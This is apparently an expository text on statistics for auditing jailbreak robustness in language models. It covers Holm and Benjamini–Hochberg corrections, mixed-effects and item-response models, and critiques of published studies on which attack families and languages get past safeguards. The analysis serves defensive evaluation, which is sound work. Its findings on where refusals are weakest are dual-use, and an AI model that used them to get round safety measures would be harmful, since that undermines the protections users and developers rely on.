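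*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test of whether changing a prompt shifts the distribution of meanings in a model's responses. The test compares many responses from before and after the change, and it does not need a yes/no verdict. It can show that an attack affects a model's answers, but a judge still has to decide whether the new answers are harmful.

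### Correcting for several comparisons

A tester who finds that the four families differ will usually want to know which of the six pairs differ. If no real differences exist, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 30 such tests have a 79% chance.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest of six with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm's method is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction. In the invented data, the tester can calculate the exact McNemar p-values after finding out which requests each attack family succeeded on. The p-value of 0.0005 for encoding against multi-turn would be below even the strictest threshold, 0.05/6.

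The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. The tester finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, and reports the tests with the k smallest p-values as differences. Suppose six tests gave p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. Holm's method would report only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg would report the first four. Holm's method suits a small number of claims that a release decision depends on, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through dozens of techniques for ones worth testing again.

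The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent ones. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers tests of whether particular documents were in a model's training data, relies on an additional exchangeability assumption to justify the method. A tester whose p-values all depend on one shared comparison group should check whether the guarantee still applies.

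Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method for small evaluations. It uses the fact that the result of one pairwise comparison limits what can be true of the others. If any two of four families differ, at most three of the six pairs can be truly equal, so after the first significant result the tester can divide 0.05 by three instead of five. Arawjo also found that the Romano–Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for correlated tests, worked well with at least 30 items.

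Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences harder to detect, so it weakens any argument that relies on finding none. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare how a group of AI agents performed on 164 programming problems with and without an attack. In one configuration, none of the comparisons was significant after Holm's correction, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the agents' final correction stage neutralises the attack "in a statistical sense". This result shows only that the tests did not detect an effect. An equivalence test would be needed to support the claim that the attack was neutralised.

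### An audit with thirty comparisons

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested defences that process a prompt before a model answers it. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts against six open-weight models without a defence, and then tested the models with each of five defences. Without a defence, four models resisted every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe.

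The paper states that it did not correct for multiple comparisons across the 30 combinations, and that marking the 11 increases was only descriptive. Applying an unpaired test to each combination gives a p-value below 0.05 in only four. These p-values are approximate because a few runs failed.

| Model and defence | Without defence | With defence | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, masking and rewriting words | 56% | 28% | 0.00006 |
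| DeepSeek-R1, deleting the end of the prompt and filtering | 0% | 11% | 0.0007 |
| Phi-4, filtering statistically unusual text | 24% | 11% | 0.016 |
| Phi-4, majority vote over altered copies | 24% | 38% | 0.03 |

Only the first two remain significant under either Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg, and only one of them is an increase. Seven of the 11 increases involved models that started at 0%. Their success rate could only stay the same or rise, so even random variation between runs would look like a harmful effect.

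The filter for unusual text detected nothing in 3,000 records, so it could not have stopped any of the attacks on Phi-4. Yet their success rate fell from 24% to 11%. Random variation between runs, or some other difference in how they were carried out, must explain that fall. A significant result can therefore show that two sets of runs differed without showing that the defence caused the difference. The same caution applies to the increase for DeepSeek-R1, since the defence as described only decides whether to flag a prompt.

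Paired tests could strengthen or weaken these results. Pratap and colleagues used unpaired tests, although the main comparisons reused the same prompts. For the increase on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 successes, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0001 if all 24 original successes were among the 38, and about 0.08 if none were. The published totals do not show how much the two sets of successes overlap, but the records for each prompt would.

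### Regression with an interaction term

A regression model can include the attack family, the safeguard and the request in one analysis. Logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of success (the log odds):

log odds = intercept + family + safeguard + family × safeguard + request

The family term measures how well an attack works on the undefended model, and the safeguard term measures the safeguard's effect on one reference family, such as role-play. The interaction term, family × safeguard, measures how much the safeguard's effect on another family differs from its effect on the reference family.

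In the invented data, the odds ratio between the safeguarded and undefended models is 0.010 for role-play and 0.21 for encoding. The interaction term for encoding is the natural logarithm of 0.21/0.010, or about 3.0. If all the interaction terms were zero, the safeguard would have the same odds ratio in every family. If we ignore the shared requests, testing this hypothesis gives a statistic of 30.9 on three degrees of freedom, almost twice the 16.0 for relative protection.

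Equal relative protection does not imply equal odds ratios. In the earlier example, where success rates fell from 80% to 8% and from 20% to 2%, the odds ratios would be 0.022 and 0.082. With enough data, the interaction would be significant even though relative protection was identical. A tester who has chosen relative protection as the main measure can calculate it from the fitted model's predicted probabilities, or fit a model that predicts the logarithm of the success rate instead of the log odds.

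An attack's effect can also depend on the subject of the request. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses about violent crimes from 1.56% to at least 14.78%. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Judging by the percentages, each starting figure appears to be based on 192 responses. If so, the 95% interval for the 20.31% rate runs from about 15% to 27%, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

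Mixed-effects logistic regression treats the request effects as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation, because there is too little data to estimate a separate fixed term for each of 200 requests. If several people rate the responses, each rater can have a random effect too. The estimated standard deviation of the request effects varies widely between studies. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* it was 2.73, so an attack had about 15 times the odds of success on a request one standard deviation easier than average. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.64 for two experiments, so a request one standard deviation easier roughly doubled the odds.

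The same study combined the methods well, using paired tests for its main conclusions and a mixed-effects model as a summary. The two broadly agreed. One contrast for Claude looked very large only because one of the conditions had no successes. A statistical model can't estimate finite log odds from a count of zero without additional assumptions, so the study treated that contrast as descriptive.

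A random effect for each request allows some requests to be easier to attack than others, but assumes that the differences between families are the same for every request. If some requests are unusually easy to attack through role-play and others through translation, the analysis will understate the uncertainty in how the families compare. The tester can add random slopes, which let the family differences vary by request, but these need more data to estimate.

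### Partial pooling of small families

Suppose the tester adds a fifth family but makes only 10 attempts, 3 of which succeed. Reporting 30% would ignore how little data there is, while using the overall average would ignore the new result. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two. On the log-odds scale,

pooled estimate = group mean + weight × (family's own estimate − group mean)

weight = τ² / (τ² + v)

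Here τ² is the true variance between families and v is the sampling variance of one family's own estimate. τ² is roughly 0.32 based on the four original families. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, v is 1/3 + 1/7, or 0.48, which gives a weight of 0.40 and lowers the estimate from 30% to about 12%. Multi-turn has 200 attempts and a weight of about 0.88, so its estimate only moves from 14% to 13%.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, present a way to do this for AI evaluations. Their Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. It also handles nested data, such as repeated attempts at questions grouped by subject. Luettgau and colleagues say it suits evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where standard tests are unreliable. Their *HiBayES*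 software analyses logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this approach, finding that methods that ignore such groupings can give biased estimates and make models appear to differ when they do not. The hierarchical Bayesian method's estimates of how reasoning affected performance were also four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling by group. The study's statistical models are part of the HiBayES package, so it may not be an independent evaluation.

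The prior can matter a lot when there are few families. In one worked example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the standard deviation between subjects is almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Their example has thousands of results, which can outweigh the prior. In the invented data, the success rates for role-play and multi-turn differ by about 1.4 on that scale, so copying the prior would pull the families' estimates towards equality, which is the hypothesis being tested. The tester should choose a wider prior and check whether the conclusions change under other priors.

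Luettgau and colleagues also say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates everything together. Partial pooling does reduce false positives by making extreme estimates less extreme. But the size of that reduction depends on how strongly the model pools the estimates, so fitting everything in one model is not enough by itself.

Their rule for deciding that two results are equal is riskier. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely within the other's. Suppose a family has 1 success in 5 attempts. Without pooling, its interval would run from a few per cent to about 60% and contain the much narrower interval for multi-turn attacks. Under this rule, the two families would count as equivalent because there is so little data on one of them.

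Pooling can also hide the weakness a tester is looking for, because it assumes that the families are similar. If the fifth family exploits a new flaw, its true success rate may well be 30%. The tester should report the original count beside the pooled estimate and make more attempts before concluding that the family is safe.

### English and Spanish prompts

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used mixed-effects models to test whether attacks work differently in English and Mexican Spanish. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni on 363 scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with an added image. The English prompts came from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), a study of older models. Two native speakers translated them into Spanish and a third checked the translations.

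Each model answered every version once in each language, for a total of 5,808 responses. Nine English-speaking raters scored the English responses and nine Spanish-speaking raters scored the Spanish ones, which produced 52,272 ratings. The raters used a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to these yes/no results. It included the three-way interaction of model, language and the presence of an image, and separate interactions of language with attack technique, how the attack used the image, and type of harm. It also included random effects for scenario and rater. They fitted a second statistical model to the full five-point ratings.

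| Model | English success rate | Spanish success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

The most vulnerable model was Pixtral in English and Qwen in Spanish. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of a successful attack on Pixtral were 3.7 times those on Qwen in English (95% interval 3.4 to 4.1) and 0.78 times in Spanish (0.71 to 0.85). Multiplying every English score by the same number could not reproduce the Spanish ranking.

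Odds ratios from such a model can be much larger than those calculated from overall success rates. Across both languages, attacks succeeded 41.2% of the time on Pixtral and 11.3% on Claude, which gives an odds ratio of 5.5, while the fitted model gives 11.6. The fitted ratio is larger because it compares the two systems on the same scenario with the same rater, whereas averaging over scenarios of very different difficulty brings the ratio closer to one.

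Ford and colleagues also report that five attack techniques became less effective in Spanish, with the largest drop for role-play (odds ratio 0.45, interval 0.36 to 0.56). Their detailed results show that these odds ratios measure each technique's change relative to a sixth, adding noise or distractions, rather than how much less effective it became. Role-play had 3.2 times the odds of success of added noise in English and about 1.5 times in Spanish. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.45, and the same calculation reproduces the odds ratios for the other four techniques.

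The same problem affects the study's claim that harmful images became more effective in Spanish. The reported odds ratio of 1.58 compares harmful images with text embedded in an image. Across all prompts with images, the success rate fell from 26.7% in English to 22.6% in Spanish. The study gives good evidence that language interacts with attack technique, but these figures do not establish that linguistic attacks became less effective in Spanish while visual attacks became more effective.

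The study's main weakness is that no rater scored both languages. If the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient, attacks would seem less successful in Spanish even if the models behaved identically in both languages. Ford and colleagues argue that leniency would shift every model's results in the same direction and so could not reverse a ranking. They are right if leniency changes the log odds equally for every model, because the change then cancels out when two models are compared.

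But leniency may not affect every model equally. A lenient rater and a strict one will both give a clear refusal the lowest score, but they may disagree about a borderline answer. English-speaking raters gave matching scores only 52.3% of the time for Pixtral's responses, compared with 70.5% for Qwen's. If that is because more of Pixtral's answers were borderline, a more lenient Spanish panel would lower Pixtral's success rate more than Qwen's. Leniency alone would not explain why Qwen's rate rose, but that rise is uncertain. On the five-point scale, the odds ratio for Qwen's change between languages was 1.33, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.16.

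The researchers also point to similar agreement within each panel, at 0.908 and 0.916 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But the raters within each panel could agree this closely even if the two panels drew the line between harmless and mildly harmful in different places.

The repeated ratings are also a problem, because nine people scored each response but the statistical model has no random effect for the response. If a language model gave an unusually harmful answer, all nine ratings could be high, and the analysis would treat them as separate evidence. In the extreme case where all nine ratings always matched, there would be only 726 independent results per language model in each language. Ignoring the pairing of scenarios, Qwen's lead over Pixtral in Spanish would then be 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8.5. The change in the gap between the two models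 from English to Spanish would be about 23 points, with an interval from 16 to 30.

The real ratings did not match perfectly, so the correct intervals are probably narrower than these. Even so, the evidence that the gap between the two models changed is much stronger than the evidence that Qwen is more vulnerable than Pixtral in Spanish. Ford and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could refit the model with a random effect for each response.

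Separating the effect of the raters from the effect of the language would require new ratings. Bilingual raters could score a random sample of responses in both languages, or translators could translate some responses so that both panels rate the same content. If the Spanish panel gave translations of Pixtral's English answers lower scores than the English panel gave the originals, at least part of the apparent difference would come from the raters or the translation instead of the model.

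## Separating a weak category from hard prompts and weak models

A category can have a high attack success rate because the safeguard is weak there, because its requests would be hard to refuse in any form, or because the tester tried it on weak models. The invented data set rules out the last two explanations, since every family uses the same requests and the same models. Published results often lack that balance. Even a balanced test doesn't show whether a family is dangerous for all requests or only a few. Item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had answered different questions, is meant to estimate the effects of the category, the requests and the models separately.

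### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability and each question, or item, has a difficulty. In a safety test, the test-taker is a language model, the item is a prompt, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. Ability therefore means a model's general tendency to respond safely, and a difficult prompt is one that gets harmful help from many models. The most common version also gives each prompt a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones:

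probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against ability. The table shows four points on the curve for each of three imaginary prompts.

| Model's ability | Prompt A (β = 0, a = 1) | Prompt B (β = 2, a = 1) | Prompt C (β = 0, a = 3) |
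|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 99.8% |

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Prompt B is harder than prompt A for every model. Prompt C is as difficult as prompt A, but it separates a model with ability −1 from one with ability 1 much more clearly.

Suppose one model has ability 2 and is tested only on prompts like B, while another has ability 0 and is tested only on prompts like A. Both respond safely half the time, so a plain average makes them look equally safe. If other models have been tested on both kinds of prompt, their results show that B is harder, and the analysis can estimate a higher ability for the first model.

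These estimates depend on the formula as well as the responses. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they make mistakes on items with different discriminations.

### Prompts that are harder in one category

A mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen cricket, even if they are as good at mathematics as the pupils who have. This is called differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when test-takers from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering an item correctly. If the groups are languages, a prompt shows DIF when it is harder to refuse in Swahili than we would expect from the model's ability and the general effect of Swahili.

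A group can have a lower success rate on every item because its members have lower ability, even though no item shows DIF. To separate DIF from a difference in ability, an analyst needs anchors, which are items assumed to work identically in both groups. Any difference on the anchors must then be a difference in ability, and the analyst can compare the other items against it.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items, which could just as well be five requests in English and Swahili. For a model of given ability, the log odds of a safe response are the same in both languages for three requests. For the other two, they are 0.6 and 0.8 higher in Swahili. Now suppose the analyst wrongly chooses the fifth request as the anchor. Setting its difference to zero raises the estimated average ability in Swahili by 0.8 and lowers all five differences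 by 0.8:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Estimate with request 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The three requests that worked identically now seem harder to refuse in Swahili. Both rows predict exactly the same responses, so more data can't show which is right.

Analysts who don't know which items are safe to use as anchors often select them from the data. They start with provisional anchors, test every item against them, keep the items that differ least as the new anchors, and repeat until the set stops changing. But each test depends on the current anchors. In the example, an analyst who starts with request 5 and keeps every request within 0.3 of zero would choose requests 4 and 5. Using their average as the new zero point gives differences of −0.7, −0.7, −0.7, −0.1 and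 0.1, so the analyst would choose the same two again and stop, even though they are the only two requests that really differ between the languages. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) warn in *Anchor Point Selection* that with real data there is no way to check whether the selection worked.

A method without known anchors has to make some other assumption. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses the solution with the smallest total absolute DIF. If all items have the same discrimination, this gives the right answer whenever more than half of them are free of DIF. In the five-request example, it would correctly set the median difference to zero. But if the true differences were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, it would treat 0.6 as the zero point and wrongly attribute DIF to the two unaffected requests.

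### Ten languages and 61 configurations

In the Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the companies' smaller and cheaper ones. They ran each model at up to four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten responses per prompt from each configuration. A language model then judged each of the about 1.9 million responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers chose ten responses per prompt after simulating data with a single underlying ability. In the simulation, the main statistical component captured 24% of the variation with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

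Their equation extends the basic formula:

log odds of a safe response = a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

- θ is the configuration's base ability.
- δ is its extra strength or weakness in a particular language.
- β is the request's difficulty in English.
- γ is the general difficulty of the language, for all requests and configurations.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, which is the DIF.
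- a is the request's discrimination.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose a request has a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1, and a configuration has an ability of 0.9. The log odds in English are 1.9, so the chance of a safe response is 87%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the chance falls to 79%. If this request also has a τ of 2, the chance falls to 33%.

To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues dropped requests that nearly all configurations refused or nearly all answered. For each remaining request, they compared English with every other language using Lord's chi-square, which measures how far an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination differ between two groups, allowing for uncertainty. The 40 requests with the lowest average chi-square became the anchors, and a tight prior held their τ values close to zero. The other requests got a horseshoe prior, which pulls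 most values towards zero but lets a few be large. They therefore assumed sparsity, meaning that most requests have little or no DIF.

Lord's chi-square needs estimates on a common scale, which the anchors are supposed to provide. Zhang and colleagues recognised this circularity and checked the anchors with two methods that compare configurations with similar total scores. The anchors showed less DIF than the other candidates, but the main check still flagged them for one type of DIF in an average of 3 of the 9 languages. Wallin and Huang explain that the total score acts as an anchor and may include items with DIF, so the check is not fully independent.

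The researchers then simulated data in which they knew which requests had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Requests with DIF | DIF in both directions equally | All DIF in one direction | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 25% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% | 40% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% | 50% |

When half the requests were harder in the same direction, the procedure did worse than choosing at random. A third simulation, based on the DIF pattern estimated from the real data, gave 27% at worst. But that pattern came from an analysis that already relied on the anchors, so the researchers describe this result as a self-consistency check.

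The anchors leave another ambiguity. Adding 0.5 to every configuration's δ for Swahili and 0.5 to Swahili's γ would change none of the predictions. The equation can therefore show that one configuration loses more than another when the language changes, but not, by itself, whether Swahili is a hard language or all the models are weak in it. How the overall effect is divided between the two depends only on the priors.

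### What the study found

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English rather than in a language with little training text. These were all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Anthropic. Attacks on Grok succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. On a second data set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were most vulnerable in English.

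Grok might have seemed safer in other languages because it didn't understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with another language model and reported an incomprehension rate of 2.2%. That figure matches the average for Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and the rate for Javanese alone was 4.0%. Even if every misunderstood Javanese request had been a successful attack, the Javanese success rate would have been at most about 19.5%, still below the rate in English. However, they instructed the checking model to count any refusal as understanding, so it would have missed cases where Grok refused after recognizing only one alarming word.

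The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, and the ability estimates for one model at different sampling settings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. By the formula used earlier for repeated attempts, the configurations therefore provide about as much information about ability as 16 test-takers. If all 61 were independent, the share most vulnerable in English would be 36%, give or take 12 percentage points. With one configuration per model, it is 6 of 16, or 38%, give or take 24 points. The 16 models are not fully independent either, because some share a developer and some may share a base model, the pretrained model that developers fine-tune. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works reliably on one model carries over more often to models with the same base. The English result is therefore weak evidence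 about how common the pattern is, though it is good evidence about Grok.

The largest prompt-specific gaps came from a question about starting a car without its key. The Bengali translation asked how to warm up a car, but the judge still marked about 57% of the responses as unsafe. The researchers found six such severe mistranslations among the largest gaps, so τ is useful for finding faulty prompts. Across all prompts, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 accurately translated prompts with large gaps and identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Large gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination. But language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation, so most gaps were specific to individual requests rather than shared across whole categories.

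The exact list of gaps depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other nine languages in turn, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but a developer who retrained a model on one list would miss many entries on another.

### How well the equation predicts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the fitted equation could predict results that were not used to fit it. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reported AUC of 0.940 comes from pooling five rounds in which they held out random results. The table instead gives averages across rounds.

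| Results held out | Full equation | Without τ | Average for same prompt and language | Average for same configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| One developer's models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

When random results were held out, the remaining data usually included the same prompt in the same language on the same model at another sampling setting. The 0.940 therefore mainly shows that the equation can fill gaps in an almost complete table. Predicting results for a new developer's models is harder, and a simple average for each prompt and language did better than the equation at that.

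The 0.875 is more relevant to a tester facing an unfamiliar category. The average for the same prompt and language falls to 0.500 in that test because it has no data on the missing language. The same request's average in the other nine languages would have been a fairer comparison, but the study did not include it. AUC also measures only how well the predictions rank the results. The equation could rank the Swahili results well and still badly misjudge how often attacks succeed in Swahili overall, which a test of equal protection must measure.

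### One dimension of safety does not mean equal protection

The equation gives each configuration a single base ability, which makes sense only if models that are safer on one kind of request are generally safer on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that could explain why results on different prompts rise and fall together. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the shared variation one score explains. On MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, well above the researchers' threshold of 3. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

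The mix of models may have raised these ratios. The Grok configurations make up about a quarter of the MultiJail sample, and many of them did much worse than the rest. If one group does worse on almost everything, most prompts will correlate with each other, and a single score will explain much of the variation even if the other models have different strengths. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much it affects the ratios.

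Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found more than one dimension in eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Their benchmarks also covered truthfulness and unnecessary refusals, so the result doesn't directly contradict the finding on MultiJail. The contextual harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because it groups AdvBench with a health benchmark, and these were the only two benchmarks the researchers scored by matching phrases.

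Protection can be unequal even when the data are perfectly one-dimensional, because one-dimensionality concerns how models rank, not how often attacks succeed. Suppose every role-play prompt has a difficulty of −3, every multi-turn prompt has a difficulty of −1, and all discriminations are 1. A model with ability 0 gives harmful help on 5% of role-play prompts and 27% of multi-turn prompts. A model with ability 1 does so on 2% and 12%. The second model is safer in both categories, so one score describes the models perfectly, but each is much weaker against multi-turn attacks. In MultiJail, 13.5% of responses to requests about child abuse were unsafe, compared with 2.2% for requests for personal information.

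A single score would fail if models ranked differently in different categories, for example if one model resisted role-play better than another but resisted encoding worse. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models and found that success varied greatly between attacks, even on newer models, but differences in difficulty alone could produce that pattern. *MMJailBench* (2026), which covers models that accept images, provides better evidence against a single score. Rewording the prompt changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points on some models, while others were more sensitive to how the instruction reached them. MultiJail can't be used to test whether rankings change between attack families, because it varies the language and the subject but not the attack technique.

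### From languages to attack families

To apply the method to attack families, a tester would replace each language with a family, so that γ became the family's general difficulty and τ the extra difficulty of one request in that family. The most immediate obstacle is the number of models, since a tester checking one safeguard may have only the safeguarded model and an undefended comparator, which is far too few to estimate the discrimination of 200 requests. Even large samples of models can give unstable results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination, or 68% after the researchers added priors to limit extreme values. With few models, mixed-effects regression is the safer choice. The tester could also take difficulty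 estimates from a published study of many models and check whether the new model does worse in one family than those estimates predict.

English worked as a reference because many models answered some of the English requests. A well-protected model refuses almost every plain request, so a tester would learn little from plain requests about which ones are difficult. An attack family with a moderate success rate would make a better reference. A tester who tries every request with several versions of each attack can also estimate a separate effect for each version.

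Anchors are harder to justify for attack families than for languages, because a good translation keeps the request the same, while an attack is meant to change how the model responds to it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the requests concern biology, half concern fraud, and a filter covers only biology. If encoding gets past the filter, every biology request becomes harder to refuse, but no fraud request does. Half the requests then have DIF in the same direction, the condition under which the Stanford procedure did worse than chance. A developer who knows about the filter can choose fraud requests as anchors before seeing any results. An outsider can repeat the analysis with several sets of anchors and treat a gap as established only if it appears with all of them.

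The equation also can't distinguish refusing an encoded request from failing to decode it. If we ignore differences between requests, encoding and role-play differ in difficulty by only about 0.2 log-odds for the safeguarded model in the invented data. But the safeguard's effect differs between them by about 3.0 log-odds, according to the interaction term calculated earlier. The tester therefore needs to include results from undefended models and add a separate safeguard term for each family.

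## Testing whether protection falls with distance from the training data

Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation is that refusal training covers only some of the prompts a model can understand. If so, protection should be strongest for prompts like those in the training data and weaker for prompts less like them. A tester who confirmed this pattern could roughly predict how well the model is protected against attack families that nobody has tried yet, which a comparison of four known families does not allow.

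### Ways to measure distance

The crudest measure of distance is whether the developer trained the safeguard on examples of an attack family or held that family out. This ignores how closely a held-out family resembles the trained ones, and the result also depends on how the tester defined the families. If translation and encoding form one family, a safeguard trained only on translation counts as trained against encoding too.

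Embedding distance gives a finer scale. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. A prompt's distance from the training data is then

distance = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any training example

Embeddings often reflect a text's subject more than its form, so a role-play prompt about fraud may be closer to a plain question about fraud than to a role-play prompt about biology. If the safeguard reacts to the role-play, embedding distance misstates how close the prompt is to the relevant training data. An embedding model that can't decode encoded requests may also place them all at nearly the same distance from the training data, whatever they ask for.

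A tester can measure how improbable a prompt is without seeing any training data. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability based on the ones before it. The average surprise of a prompt with T tokens is

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The improbability of a prompt's text is high for gibberish and low for ordinary prose, but it measures distance from text in general, not from the refusal training data. A fluent story that hides a harmful request is fairly probable text even if no refusal example resembled it, and a badly misspelt plain request is improbable even though it is close to many refusal examples. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, one filter blocked every prompt that carried a machine-optimised string of characters but none of 100 fluent attack prompts. The guard model blocked 96% to 98%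 of plain, fluent and optimised prompts, so the improbability of the text made little difference to its block rate.

Improbable text is also not always an attack. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when two safety classifiers give the same prompt very different scores. It flagged 75.5% of 49 prompts that carried optimised strings, but only 12.2% of the same prompts with random strings of the same length. The signal also disappeared when neither classifier in the pair was the one under attack. Both kinds of string would count as far from ordinary text, but the optimised ones worked by exploiting a particular classifier.

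For attacks that change the language, a tester can estimate distance from the training data by ranking languages by how much training text exists in each. This ranking doesn't separate two effects, since a model that has seen little Javanese may be worse both at refusing harmful requests in Javanese and at understanding them. The ranking can also fail to predict which languages are most vulnerable. Over a third of the configurations in the Stanford study were most vulnerable in English, the language with the most training text.

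Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measure distance inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "concepts" from a list of thousands, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that description. An unusual input tends to need more concepts and rarer ones, and the rebuilt version tends to be less accurate. Their score adds the two signs together:

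score = rebuilding error / typical error + Σ z × log((1 − p)/p)

Here z is how strongly a concept is active, and p is the share of ordinary examples in which it appears. A concept that appears in half of those examples adds nothing, while one that appears in 1% of them adds 4.6 for each unit of z.

It is hard to say what lies outside the training data of a model trained on a huge body of text, so Suresh and colleagues began with a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors. When every word contained an error, the model activated nearly 30% more concepts than it did for clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 5% of the words of exam questions cut accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active concepts rose as errors increased. Suresh and colleagues also report that the method flags successful jailbreaks as unusual.

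The score is promising because it places every prompt on one scale, but it measures distance from ordinary text instead of from refusal examples. A tester would also need scores for the jailbreaks that failed. If those were just as unusual, distance would not explain why the others worked. The scores should come from the undefended comparator, because refusal training may change the internal activity.

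The main obstacle to most of these measures is that developers rarely publish their refusal training data. A developer could sort the tester's prompts into bands by distance from that data and return only the band labels, preferably before anyone runs the attacks. Otherwise, a tester can study an open model with published fine-tuning data, or use whether a prompt was published as a proxy for whether it was in the training data.

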